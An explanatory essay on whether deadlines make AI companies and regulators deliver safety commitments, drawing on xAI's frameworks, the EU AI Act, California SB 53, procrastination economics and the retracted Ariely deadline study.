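# Do hard deadlines get AI safety commitments delivered?

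## What a dated safety commitment is and what counts as delivery

A dated safety commitment is a public promise, or a legal duty, to complete a named piece of AI safety work by a calendar date. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft policy on severe risks and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It released the update on 20 August, more than three months late. The next version is dated 30 December 2025, two days before a California law began to require such a document, and in it xAI says it complies with that law. Much of the December text repeats the August version. These dates don't establish whether either deadline made xAI's models safer.

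### The terms

A frontier AI company builds models at or near the best that anyone has. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies that the UK government published, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the best models improve. *California SB 53* (2025) instead sets a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

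A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its strongest models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what safeguards it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs new protections, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. A company could therefore meet a promise only to "publish a safety framework" with one that sets no thresholds.

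The European Union has a code of practice that companies sign rather than write. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps makers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

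An application date is the day from which people must obey a duty in a law that is already in force. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets different application dates for different chapters. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but no regulator could enforce them at that point. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), its AI Office would gain that power a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. California left a shorter gap. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026.

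A deadline is hard if the recipient refuses late work, or if missing it brings a penalty that the person bound by it cannot waive. It is soft if that person can move it or miss it with little consequence. xAI's three-month deadline was soft because the company had set it for itself and could let it slip. California's deadline is hard, but its penalty is not very large. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the rule starts to apply to a developer.

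A hard date can also be changed, but only by someone other than the person it binds. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), EU legislators postponed most of these rules to 2 December 2027, completing the change about a week before the old date.

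Capability-triggered commitments have no date and fall due when a model reaches a stated ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and delays release or further development until it does. In its worked example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person reliably fails to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

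People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can agree on such a promise, which is much of its appeal. A company still has to turn it into a schedule by estimating when the ability will arrive and hiring enough security staff to be ready by then. The due date also depends on measuring the ability. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could build the weapon with a model and basic equipment. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier proxies, often questions about biology or chemistry. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a buffer, with the safeguards due when tests show that the ability is near. A company that runs and interprets its own tests has some control over when its promise falls due.

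### Five facts and four outcomes

Five facts describe any of these commitments well enough to compare it with another:

1. Who set the date. Whoever set it can usually move it.
2. What was due. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Whether its security would stop a capable thief is much harder to see from outside.
3. Who checked. This may be a regulator, a paid auditor or nobody in particular. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, credited a watchdog group, The Midas Project, with noting that xAI had missed its date.
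4. What followed from missing it, whether a fine, some bad press or nothing.
5. What the company or government delivered, and how late.

A reader can settle much of this before the deadline, as the Seoul promises show. The British and South Korean governments announced them in May 2024, and each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The text doesn't name anyone to check whether the companies delivered. The companies are asked to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, "if at all". The deadline was soft because there was no penalty for missing it.

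The fifth fact can be any of four outcomes. A commitment is delivered in substance if the company has done the work the promise was for. It is delivered in form if the promised document or step exists on time but changes little about the risk. It is revised if someone moves the date or softens the wording before the deadline. It lapses if the date passes and the company has neither delivered anything nor withdrawn the promise.

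A reworded commitment is easy to miss because the record afterwards shows that everyone is keeping it. The AI Act originally required providers and users of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the 2026 amendments, they need only support the development of that literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Companies also reword their voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest of them had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Governments also miss deadlines. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would supervise AI systems, and about a year later several still had not.

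Lateness is separate from these outcomes and should be recorded in days or weeks alongside what was delivered, because a serious framework three months late may be worth more than an empty one delivered on time.

The hardest part of judging delivery is telling form from substance. For example, suppose a company promises in January to complete an outside security audit by 30 June. The audit will cover how well the company protects its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

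In one version of the story, the company hires the auditors in February and lets them try to break in. In April they get from a contractor's laptop to the server that holds the weights. The company closes that route, the auditors try again and fail, and on 30 June the company publishes a summary of both attempts.

In the other version, the company hires the auditors on 9 June. They have three weeks, so they read the security policies and interview two managers, and the contract excludes the weights server. Their letter, dated 30 June, confirms that the company has a security policy, but the contractor's laptop still has the same access it had in January.

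Either way, the company can truthfully announce that it completed the audit on schedule, and anyone tracking kept promises would count this as one. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider needs to know what the contract covered and what the company changed as a result. Companies have reasons not to publish that, some of them good, since a list of weak points would also help someone trying to break in.

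Outsiders therefore often have to judge substance from the document alone, and they can disagree. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch concluded that the August framework did very little to reduce risk. One of the framework's release criteria was that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, whatever the pass mark. A reader who thinks honesty tests are a reasonable start would judge the framework less harshly, though probably not its pass mark. A document has substance if it changed what the company did, for example if the company held back a release or closed a security hole because of what it had written.

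### What would have happened without the date

Suppose now that the delivery is real. It still does not follow that the date brought it about. Say ten companies promise a framework by a certain day and nine publish in time. If seven of them would have published by then anyway, the date accounts for two:

effect of the date = share that delivered with it − share that would have delivered without it = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2

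We can count the 0.9 but can't observe the 0.7, because the same companies never went through the same months without the date. In the Seoul case, the delivery rate without a date was clearly above zero. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks since September 2023, eight months before the promise, and three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, already had one. A date may also change when work arrives without changing whether it does. Getting the work three months earlier matters if a powerful model comes out in the meantime, but a count of kept promises doesn't capture that benefit.

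A high rate of punctual delivery may also reflect undemanding promises, because people are readier to accept a date for work that they have nearly finished or expect to find easy. Research on international treaties has faced the same problem. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding that states generally keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. But they rejected the conclusion others drew, that enforcement hardly matters, because states often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

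Something similar happened with California's law. An early version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that requirement was removed when the bill was narrowed to address opposition. The duties to publish a framework and comply with it remained. Any later measure of how punctually companies obey the law will therefore cover only the duties that were enacted, and will not count the lack of audits as a failure.

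Who signs a commitment matters as much as its content. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply because a legal commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which limits members' restrictions on payments for trade, and attributed much of the apparent compliance to screening, meaning that the states that signed were already inclined to comply. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed her statistics and made a logical point that seems right regardless of them. A commitment can both screen and constrain, so evidence that willing states sign first does not show that signing has no effect on them.

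For AI, this means that if a code's signatories had a better record than the companies that refused to sign, it would be weak evidence that signing changed their behavior, because a company that already pays for outside testing gives up less by signing.

The bias can also run the other way. If a company or legislature sets an ambitious date to speed up work, the deadline may have helped even if it was missed. The AI Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, ten weeks late but still 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. It might have taken longer without a deadline, but the delay alone doesn't show whether it would have.

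Comparing the same actor with and without a binding date would get closer to an answer. xAI's record is a rough example. The company missed a soft date and met a legal one, but by the winter it had its August text to edit, so meeting the legal date took less new work. A fairer comparison would keep the task the same, with one company producing the same sort of report sometimes under a legal date and sometimes under its own promise.

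The other kind uses two dates in one law, only one of which moved. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office could begin enforcing the duties for new general-purpose models on the same day. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, and the enforcement date did not change. If preparation for the high-risk rules then slowed while work on the general-purpose duties continued as before, that would be decent evidence that companies had been working because of the date. It would not be conclusive, because the two sets of rules bind partly different companies, and because legislators chose to move the date for which technical standards were running late, so the work was already behind.

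A closer match exists within Article 50 of the Act, which covers transparency. Most of the article kept its application date of 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the paragraph on AI-generated content to 2 December 2026 for certain existing systems. Some companies will have had to meet both dates with the same staff.

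## How a deadline can speed work, delay it or cheapen it

Economists have found several reasons why a deadline can affect what a company does even when there is no penalty for missing it, and not all of them favour deadlines. On the simplest view, such a deadline should change nothing, because a company runs a safety test immediately if it is worth the cost, and setting a date doesn't change whether it is.

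### Present bias

Ask people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, and nearly everyone picks the seven. Ask them again on the morning of 1 April and most will put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, offer this as everyday observation and build a model on it. They call the tendency present bias: people give extra weight to costs and benefits felt now over all later ones. In the model, a person values a plan as

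value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the present period is, u₁ is the same for the next period, and so on. δ is ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion, while β is present bias, which applies once to every future period. O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ to 1 for most of their analysis, so that only β causes delay.

Suppose a safety evaluation would take a team 6 units of effort this week, and each week of waiting adds 1, perhaps because the people who know the model best move to other projects. If β is 0.8, the team weighs future effort at 80% of its actual size. Next week the evaluation would take 7 units, but today that feels like 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so the team waits. A week later the choice is between 7 now and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the team waits again. The same happens every week, so without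 a deadline, a team that always expects to do the work next week never does it.

Now suppose the team must finish by week 4. When it acts depends on whether it sees its own delay coming.

| Week | Cost of acting now | How waiting feels to a team that expects to act next week | How waiting feels to a team that foresees its own delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.6 (it will act in week 2) |
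| 2 | 7 | 6.4 | 7.2 (it would act in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 (it would act in week 4) |
| 4 | 9 | no choice left | no choice left |

The team that doesn't foresee its delay, which O'Donoghue and Rabin would call naive, does the evaluation in week 4 at a cost of 9. The other team knows in week 2 that if it waits, it will wait again in week 3 and do the evaluation in week 4. In week 2 that later cost of 9 feels like 7.2, which is more than the cost of 7 for acting immediately, so the team acts. A team with no present bias would have acted in week 1. The paper's own example has the same pattern. Someone must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report, the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. The naive person writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

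A one-week deadline would have saved the naive team 3 units, but that team would never ask for one, because it thinks it will finish next week anyway. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) reaches the same conclusion with a model where the cost of the task also varies at random. In that model, only people who foresee their own delay choose a binding deadline earlier than the one they already have. A company that binds itself to a date may therefore know that it tends to delay. A date that it can miss without penalty, as xAI did, doesn't change any number in the table.

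Even a mild bias can do damage if each delay is short. With β at 0.95, the team isn't tempted to wait a week, because the discounted cost of waiting is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65, more than the cost of 6 for acting now. It is tempted to wait a day, because that adds only about 0.14 to the cost, and 0.95 × 6.14 is roughly 5.8. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for naive people, who don't foresee their own delay, these small losses can add up to a severe one however slight the bias. People who do foresee their delay lose little from a slight bias.

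The company applies the same discount to the penalty for missing the date. Suppose the evaluation still costs 6 on the last day, and a company that misses the date pays a penalty the next week and never has to do the work. It does the work only if 0.8 × penalty is more than 6, so the penalty must exceed 7.5. If delay has already raised the cost to 9, the penalty must exceed 11.25.

A late fee can be much smaller if the company still has to do the work after paying it. The company then compares 6 today with 0.8 × (7 + fee) next week, so any fee above 0.5 is enough to make it act today. On this arithmetic, a modest weekly charge works better than a large single fine that the company can pay instead of doing the work.

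All of this describes a person, and applying it to a company takes an extra step. Managers may well act as if β were below 1 when their bonuses depend on this quarter's release, or when they expect to leave before the consequences appear. But a company may also neglect safety work because it doesn't value it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that from a low β. The model is open to doubt even for individuals. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested its prediction about foresight and found that people aware of their bias finished later than people who weren't.

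### What a cut-off takes away

Delay can also be sensible. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, point out that when the cost of effort changes over time, the best plan may be to wait for a good moment. Say an evaluation is worth 10 to a company. It costs 4 in a week when the right engineers are free and 14 in a week when a product release has taken them, and the odds are even. The company should do it only in a free week. If it has one week, it finishes with probability 0.5. If it has three, the probability is

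1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

A hard cut-off after the first week therefore lowers the chance of completion by more than a third. The company loses the right to do the task later. Economists call the value of that right "option value", because the right resembles a stock option, which lets its holder trade a share later at a fixed price. Hyndman and Bisin solve part of their model with the mathematics of stock options.

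Present bias makes this worse. In the model's extreme case, where "now" lasts only an instant, naive people with no deadline never do a task that takes any effort. With a deadline, they wait until the last moment and then do the task only if it takes little enough effort. In the example above, such a company does the work only if its engineers aren't too busy in the final week, so it finishes half the time whether its deadline is one week away or twenty.

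People who wait may also underestimate how long the job will take. Bisin and Hyndman found signs of this overconfidence among students, and their estimates suggest that letting partly naive students set their own deadlines made them finish less often.

How a deadline affects safety work depends a good deal on what happens once it is missed. A regulator that refused a late safety framework would leave the public with no framework, so regulators would rarely want a strict cut-off, after which late work is refused. A weekly fee allows late completion but charges for each week of delay. The case for a strict cut-off is stronger when late work is worth little, as with a test meant to decide whether a model is safe to release.

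### Visible dates and hidden quality

Contracts for commercial buildings commonly include a bonus for finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though builders are often late and delays can make a house miserable to live in. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) attributes the difference to how well the client can check quality. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify quality and monitor it. A homeowner can tell when the work is late but has no good measure of a builder's attention to detail.

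In the model, the builder divides his time between punctuality and care, and the client can measure only punctuality. An hour spent on either is equally tiring. He will work some hours for a fixed fee, because up to a point he doesn't mind working. A job done without any care is worth nothing to the client, however prompt it is.

Suppose the builder willingly works 10 hours, and the client's benefit is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. Under a fixed fee, he is happy to split his time as the client asks, and an even split gives a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. If the client adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder moves all his time to speed. He may even work longer, say 12 hours, but the benefit is then 12 × 0 = 0. Any bonus, however small, has this effect, so the best contract has no bonus.

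That result is so stark because the model treats the two kinds of work as perfect rivals for the builder's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Without the term for the risk that the worker bears, it amounts to

best bonus = value of extra punctuality − (value of extra care × care lost per unit of punctuality gained)

Suppose an extra unit of punctuality is worth 5 and an extra unit of care is worth 8. If each unit of punctuality reduces care by half a unit, the best bonus for punctuality is 5 − 4 = 1, far below what punctuality is worth. If it reduces care by 0.7 units, the best bonus is 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, so rewarding punctuality at all does harm. Punctuality and care can also reinforce each other. If each unit of punctuality instead adds a quarter of a unit of care, the best bonus rises to 5 + 2 = 7.

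A fine for lateness works like a bonus for punctuality, so the formula also applies to dated safety commitments. The effect of a deadline depends largely on what is due. If a company owes a letter from its auditors by 30 June, the hours spent on the letter are taken from testing. If it owes a log of every attempt to break into its servers, with the result of each, it can't honestly produce the log without making the attempts, so the deadline also pushes it to do the hidden work of testing.

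Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company might have some staff file reports on time and others look for dangerous abilities. They also suggest making the competing activity less rewarding. The next release is usually the main competitor for a safety team's time, so a rule that holds back the release until the safety work is complete reduces what the company gains by neglecting that work. But the rule also gives the company a strong reason to declare the work complete, so someone else has to be able to check.

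They acknowledge a rival to their account of building contracts, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void a clause about timing. Deadlines for AI safety work have the same problem, since the model under test may change several times before the report is due. *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a study of US government agencies, also lists lower-quality decisions among the side effects of deadlines. It adds that if courts excuse agencies with a deadline from consulting the public, agencies may use the deadline to avoid consultation.

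### Whether the date will hold

A company that faces a legal date also has to guess whether lawmakers will move it. Suppose preparing costs 4, being unready when the rule applies costs 10, and the chance of a postponement is q. If the company treats a postponed cost as no cost, it expects to lose 10 × (1 − q) by not preparing. It prepares only if

4 < 10 × (1 − q), which means q < 0.6

Treating a postponed cost as zero is a strong assumption. If the company expects to spend the 4 later and counts it at half, not preparing costs 10 × (1 − q) + 2q, so the company prepares as long as q is no more than 0.75. A rumour that lawmakers will abandon a rule therefore does more harm than a rumour that they will delay it.

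The companies influence q. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they wouldn't live there. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each of the government's decisions is reasonable given the houses already there, but deciding afresh each time is a mistake because people predict the decision and build in anticipation of it.

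The same thing can happen with a compliance date. Let q be 0.2 + 0.6 × the share of companies that are unready. Then q is 0.2 if every company prepares and 0.8 if none does, and in either case each company made the right choice. The law and the costs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what companies expect of one another. Preparing stops being the better choice once more than two thirds are unready. In an industry with many small firms, no single firm can change that share much, but frontier AI has few developers, and one or two of them might change it on purpose. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, analyse this strategy for environmental rules, where a firm forces the regulator to drop a rule by declining to invest.

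Companies can also prepare by halves. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, models a firm that can improve its product early and cheaply or at the last minute and expensively. If a is the cost factor for early work, b the factor for late work and p the chance of relief, the firm makes this share of the ideal early investment:

share = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − p))

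When late work costs three times as much as early work, a 50% chance of relief from the deadline reduces investment by only 20%. An 80% chance cuts it in half, and certain relief eliminates it. The harm from doubt about a deadline is therefore modest at first and grows faster as relief becomes more likely.

Kleit had in mind the American fuel-economy standards that Congress set in 1975 for cars from 1978 onwards. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it only as those years began. By then it was too late to redesign any cars, so without relief the companies would have had to restrict which models they sold.

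Kleit observes that governments sometimes enforce such dates, although this logic, taken to its end, implies that they never do. In the 1970s carmakers complained loudly about pollution rules and won some delay, but they did install the equipment. He explains this by who makes the decision. A president who weighs the welfare of the whole country may want to grant relief when firms aren't ready. The agency in charge answers to the congressional committee that wrote the rule, and it would rather enforce. Firms can't tell in advance whether the president will manage to overrule the agency, so they invest. The president also has a reason to refuse relief, because granting it would lead firms to expect it at the next date.

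A default consequence, a result written into the rule that takes effect by itself when the date passes, affects q differently. American lawyers call one version a hammer. Congress tells an agency to write a rule by a certain day and adds that, if it doesn't, a rule already in the statute will apply. Brad Lipton's *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues that Congress should use hammers much more often, and mentions AI among the subjects on which it will be tempted to leave hard decisions to agencies. His central point is that doing nothing passes for neutrality when there is no default, although it favours those who want no rule, whereas a default lets the rule take effect if nothing is done. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) mentions both hammers and the more familiar way to enforce such deadlines, a court order telling the agency to act, which somebody has to sue to get.

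In the example, suppose a default makes postponement harder, so that q, the chance of postponement, becomes 0.1 + 0.3 × the share unready. Even if no company prepares, q is only 0.4, below the 0.6 at which preparing stops being worthwhile. Each company should then prepare regardless of what it expects the others to do, which rules out the outcome in which nobody prepares. It is uncertain how far a real default would lower q. The AI Act's application dates would have taken effect automatically, yet legislators still postponed most of the high-risk rules.

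Making the consequence harsher is less reliable. If being unready costs 20 instead of 10, companies prepare up to q = 0.8. But lawmakers may be unwilling to enforce a penalty that would shut down half an industry. If that raises q to 0.85, the harsher rule produces less preparation than a milder one that lawmakers would let take effect.

### What the evidence could show

If present bias is the main cause of delay, work should bunch just before the deadline, and an earlier deadline should bring the work forward with little drop in how much gets finished. Bunching alone is weak evidence of present bias, because people who sensibly wait for a convenient week also become less choosy as time runs out. Moving the deadline is a better test, because if companies are waiting for a good moment, an earlier deadline should mean that fewer of them finish.

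Under the multitask model, work done to a deadline should be worst in the parts that nobody checks and about as good as usual in the rest. If quality falls equally throughout, lack of time is the more likely cause. For voluntary pledges, the model suggests that companies will publish documents close to the promised day but fall behind on costlier work that outsiders can't see, such as security against theft.

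If companies doubt that a deadline will be kept, they will probably slow their preparation when a delay becomes likely, which may be months before any law changes. Postponements are probably more common when many companies are unready, and less common when whoever decides prefers to enforce the deadline. Once lawmakers have moved a date, companies will probably prepare less for the new one.

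## What controlled experiments on deadlines found

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines improve work was a proofreading study. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) described paying 60 people to correct three texts of about ten pages, each with 100 planted mistakes. People earned 10 cents for every mistake they found and lost $1 for every day a text was late. One group had to hand in a text every seven days, another could hand in all three after 21 days, and the rest chose their own dates within the same period.

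*Psychological Science* retracted the study in September 2026. The study had reported that the group with weekly dates found 136 of the 300 mistakes on average, the group with a single final date found 71, and people who chose their own dates came in between. These results seemed to show that people know they need deadlines but set them badly, so someone else should set them. For AI safety, that would favour a regulator's evenly spaced milestones over a date that a company picks for itself.

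### The replication

The first challenge to the proofreading result came from a failed replication by the two economists behind the option-value argument. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) reran the experiment with 124 people at an American university. Neither of the original researchers could supply the instructions, so Hyndman and Bisin rebuilt the materials. They used the same software to generate meaningless but grammatical texts, planted 100 mistakes in each, and randomly assigned people weekly deadlines, a single final deadline or a free choice. They moved the work online and doubled the pay to 20 cents a mistake and the late penalty to $2 a day. Everyone also received $5 at the start, with another $5 held back to cover penalties.

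The type of deadline made no detectable difference to the number of mistakes people found, how late they were or how much they earned. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each. A score of at least 3.07 on the statistical test would have counted as evidence of an effect, and the three scores were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22. Hyndman and Bisin had already run a nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024, with the same result.

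Many participants in the replication dropped out. Only about 50 of the 124 submitted all three texts, whereas the 2002 paper implied that everyone had finished everything. The group with weekly deadlines submitted the most, but still only 52% of its texts. It found at least one mistake in 46% of its assigned texts, so roughly one submission in nine contained no valid corrections. These submissions are a very small-scale example of delivery in form, and Hyndman and Bisin point out that their payment scheme gave people a reason to submit even poor work. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance.

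The abstract of the published version calls the effect of deadlines "negligible", which is a little strong for a study of this size. Groups of about 40 give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but only about a 15% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The replication therefore rules out anything like the original result, but not a small benefit. People given interim dates also finished some of the work earlier, though it was no better overall. Earlier completion alone could be useful for a safety test that has to precede a model's release.

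### The tampering and the retraction

Hyndman received what appeared to be the original data by email in 2006. In 2023 he passed the files to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write Data Colada, a blog that checks published behavioural research. They examined the files closely after learning that the replication was about to appear, because the 2002 paper was so influential, with more than 2,100 citations. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they reported that they could reproduce every average in the proofreading study from these files, and concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up.

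The gap between 136 and 71 corrections is 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the height gap between men and women, which is about 1.8. In the group with a single final date, 18 of the 20 people had exactly the same score as another participant on each of the three texts, and the matching participants' ID numbers were always ten apart. Scores on different texts were only weakly correlated, at 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication. People who estimate how long a job took usually give a round number, as 85% of the answers in the replication did. In the 2002 data only 11.7% were round, about what chance would produce.

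The 2002 paper also reported on two classes of professionals at MIT who had to write three short papers. One class had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines and the other chose its own. The class with fixed deadlines earned higher final grades, 88.8 against 85.8, and the paper said that students who chose evenly spaced deadlines did almost as well. According to *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), someone had changed 13 final grades in the class that chose its own deadlines. Twelve of the changes favoured the claim about evenly spaced deadlines, and the claim no longer holds when the original grades are restored. It was not in a 2001 draft of the paper, after which a reviewer had asked for evidence of that kind.

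The gap between the two classes remains after that correction, but it was never strong evidence, because the experiment assigned whole classes to a type of deadline instead of assigning each student at random. Years before the retraction, Bisin and Hyndman had noticed that the gap wasn't significant for the three short papers, the only work whose due dates differed between the classes.

The journal retracted the study on 2 September. According to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026), the journal said it could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and both authors agreed to the retraction. The notice does not establish who altered anything.

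Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and wrote that much or all of the data were false. He said he had never had access to the data behind the published studies, which Data Colada says is true to the best of its knowledge. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that he asked the journal for a retraction on 23 July, more than a month before the blog posts appeared.

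In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said that he could not answer people's questions from his records or memory. He had earlier refused Hyndman and Bisin permission to publish an analysis of the files, partly on the grounds that the files might not be the actual data. In a video on 31 August, he said that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. His advice to anyone who had lived by the idea of committing to a deadline was to "believe it less".

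There is still good evidence that many people want to bind themselves to deadlines, which Wertenbroch distinguishes from whether doing so helps them. In the replication, about nine in ten of the people who could choose their dates set binding ones before the final deadline, on average 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. They gained nothing from this and risked late penalties. An AI company that volunteers a date may likewise sincerely want the pressure and still be no more likely to finish.

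### When late work counts for nothing

Late texts in the proofreading study still earned money, but Bisin and Hyndman's own experiment, run in 2010 and 2011, used hard deadlines. Students at New York University had two weeks to alphabetize three lists of 150 or 200 words, for $15 a list. They earned nothing for a list until they had fixed every mistake, and the software showed that a list had a mistake but not where it was. Students with no interim deadlines completed 47.0% of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines completed 40.6%, and those who could set their own completed 36.8%. Only the difference between 47.0% and 36.8% was statistically significant.

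In the group with imposed interim deadlines, completions rose sharply just before each date. By the first two dates, this group had finished at least as many lists as the group without interim deadlines. But the other group kept finishing lists afterwards and was ahead by the end, so a count taken on either of those dates would have made the deadlines look harmless or even helpful.

This fits the option-value argument, but the details also suggest a more ordinary problem, that students started late and then made mistakes. Those who began a few hours before a deadline finished the list less than half the time, while those who began at least a week before finished it at least 70% of the time. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of student who starts early, but starting late also leaves less time to find mistakes.

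Before they started, the students put the chance of finishing all three lists at between 83% and 90%, but only about a third finished the last one. Of the students who tried the first list and gave up, 92% never attempted the second. If people in a company react the same way, setting too tight a deadline for an early milestone could cause it to miss later ones too.

Bisin and Hyndman also ran a version with a single list due in a week. Among students who could set an earlier deadline, 57.1% finished, compared with 45.6% of those who couldn't, but with only 81 people this difference could easily be chance. The students whose survey answers suggested they were most likely to have present bias finished the single list later than the others, as the theory predicts, but they kept pace when there were three lists, perhaps because a series of tasks prompts people to plan.

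Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*, tested a much longer job. Students could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours in a monitored room over five weeks. One group also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Hyndman and Bisin report that about 40% of that group completed the job, versus over 60% of students who could spread the hours as they liked. An earlier version, *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (2010), reported more cautiously that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination or increase completion.

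Part of this drop comes from the rules themselves. Under weekly targets, a student willing to do all 75 hours could still fail by doing them in the wrong weeks, for instance by putting off the second week's hours because of exams. Whether that is a real loss depends on why the interim dates exist. If a company must test a model every month because the model keeps changing, a test in March doesn't make up for one missed in February. But if the monthly dates exist only to keep a single long report on track, rejecting the report over a missed milestone would waste good work.

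None of the three experiments compared a late fee with a cut-off on the same job, and the proofreading replication differed from the other two in the task, the pay and the students. So we can't conclude from them that late fees are harmless and cut-offs harmful.

### When a short deadline helps

Deadlines look more effective when the task is small. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people drawn at random from New Zealand's electoral roll. Anyone who filled in a five-minute online survey would earn $10 for a charity. Each letter gave a deadline of about a week, one of about a month, or no deadline.

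Knowles and colleagues also review earlier experiments, including two similar to their own. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Taubinsky (2014) invited people to a survey they could not complete until at least the next day. The table gives the share of people who completed each task.

| Experiment | Short deadline | Long deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
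| Tversky and Shafir | 60% (5 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |
| Taubinsky | 59% (2 days) | 42% (21 days) | not tested |
| Knowles and colleagues | 6.6% (1 week) | 5.5% (1 month) | 8.3% |

Tversky and Shafir, Shu and Gneezy (2010), and Knowles and colleagues all found that more people responded to a short deadline than to a long one. Shu and Gneezy tested café and cinema vouchers, which people used more often when the vouchers expired in two or three weeks than when they lasted six weeks or two months. Having no deadline drew the fewest responses in Tversky and Shafir's experiment but the most in Knowles and colleagues' experiment.

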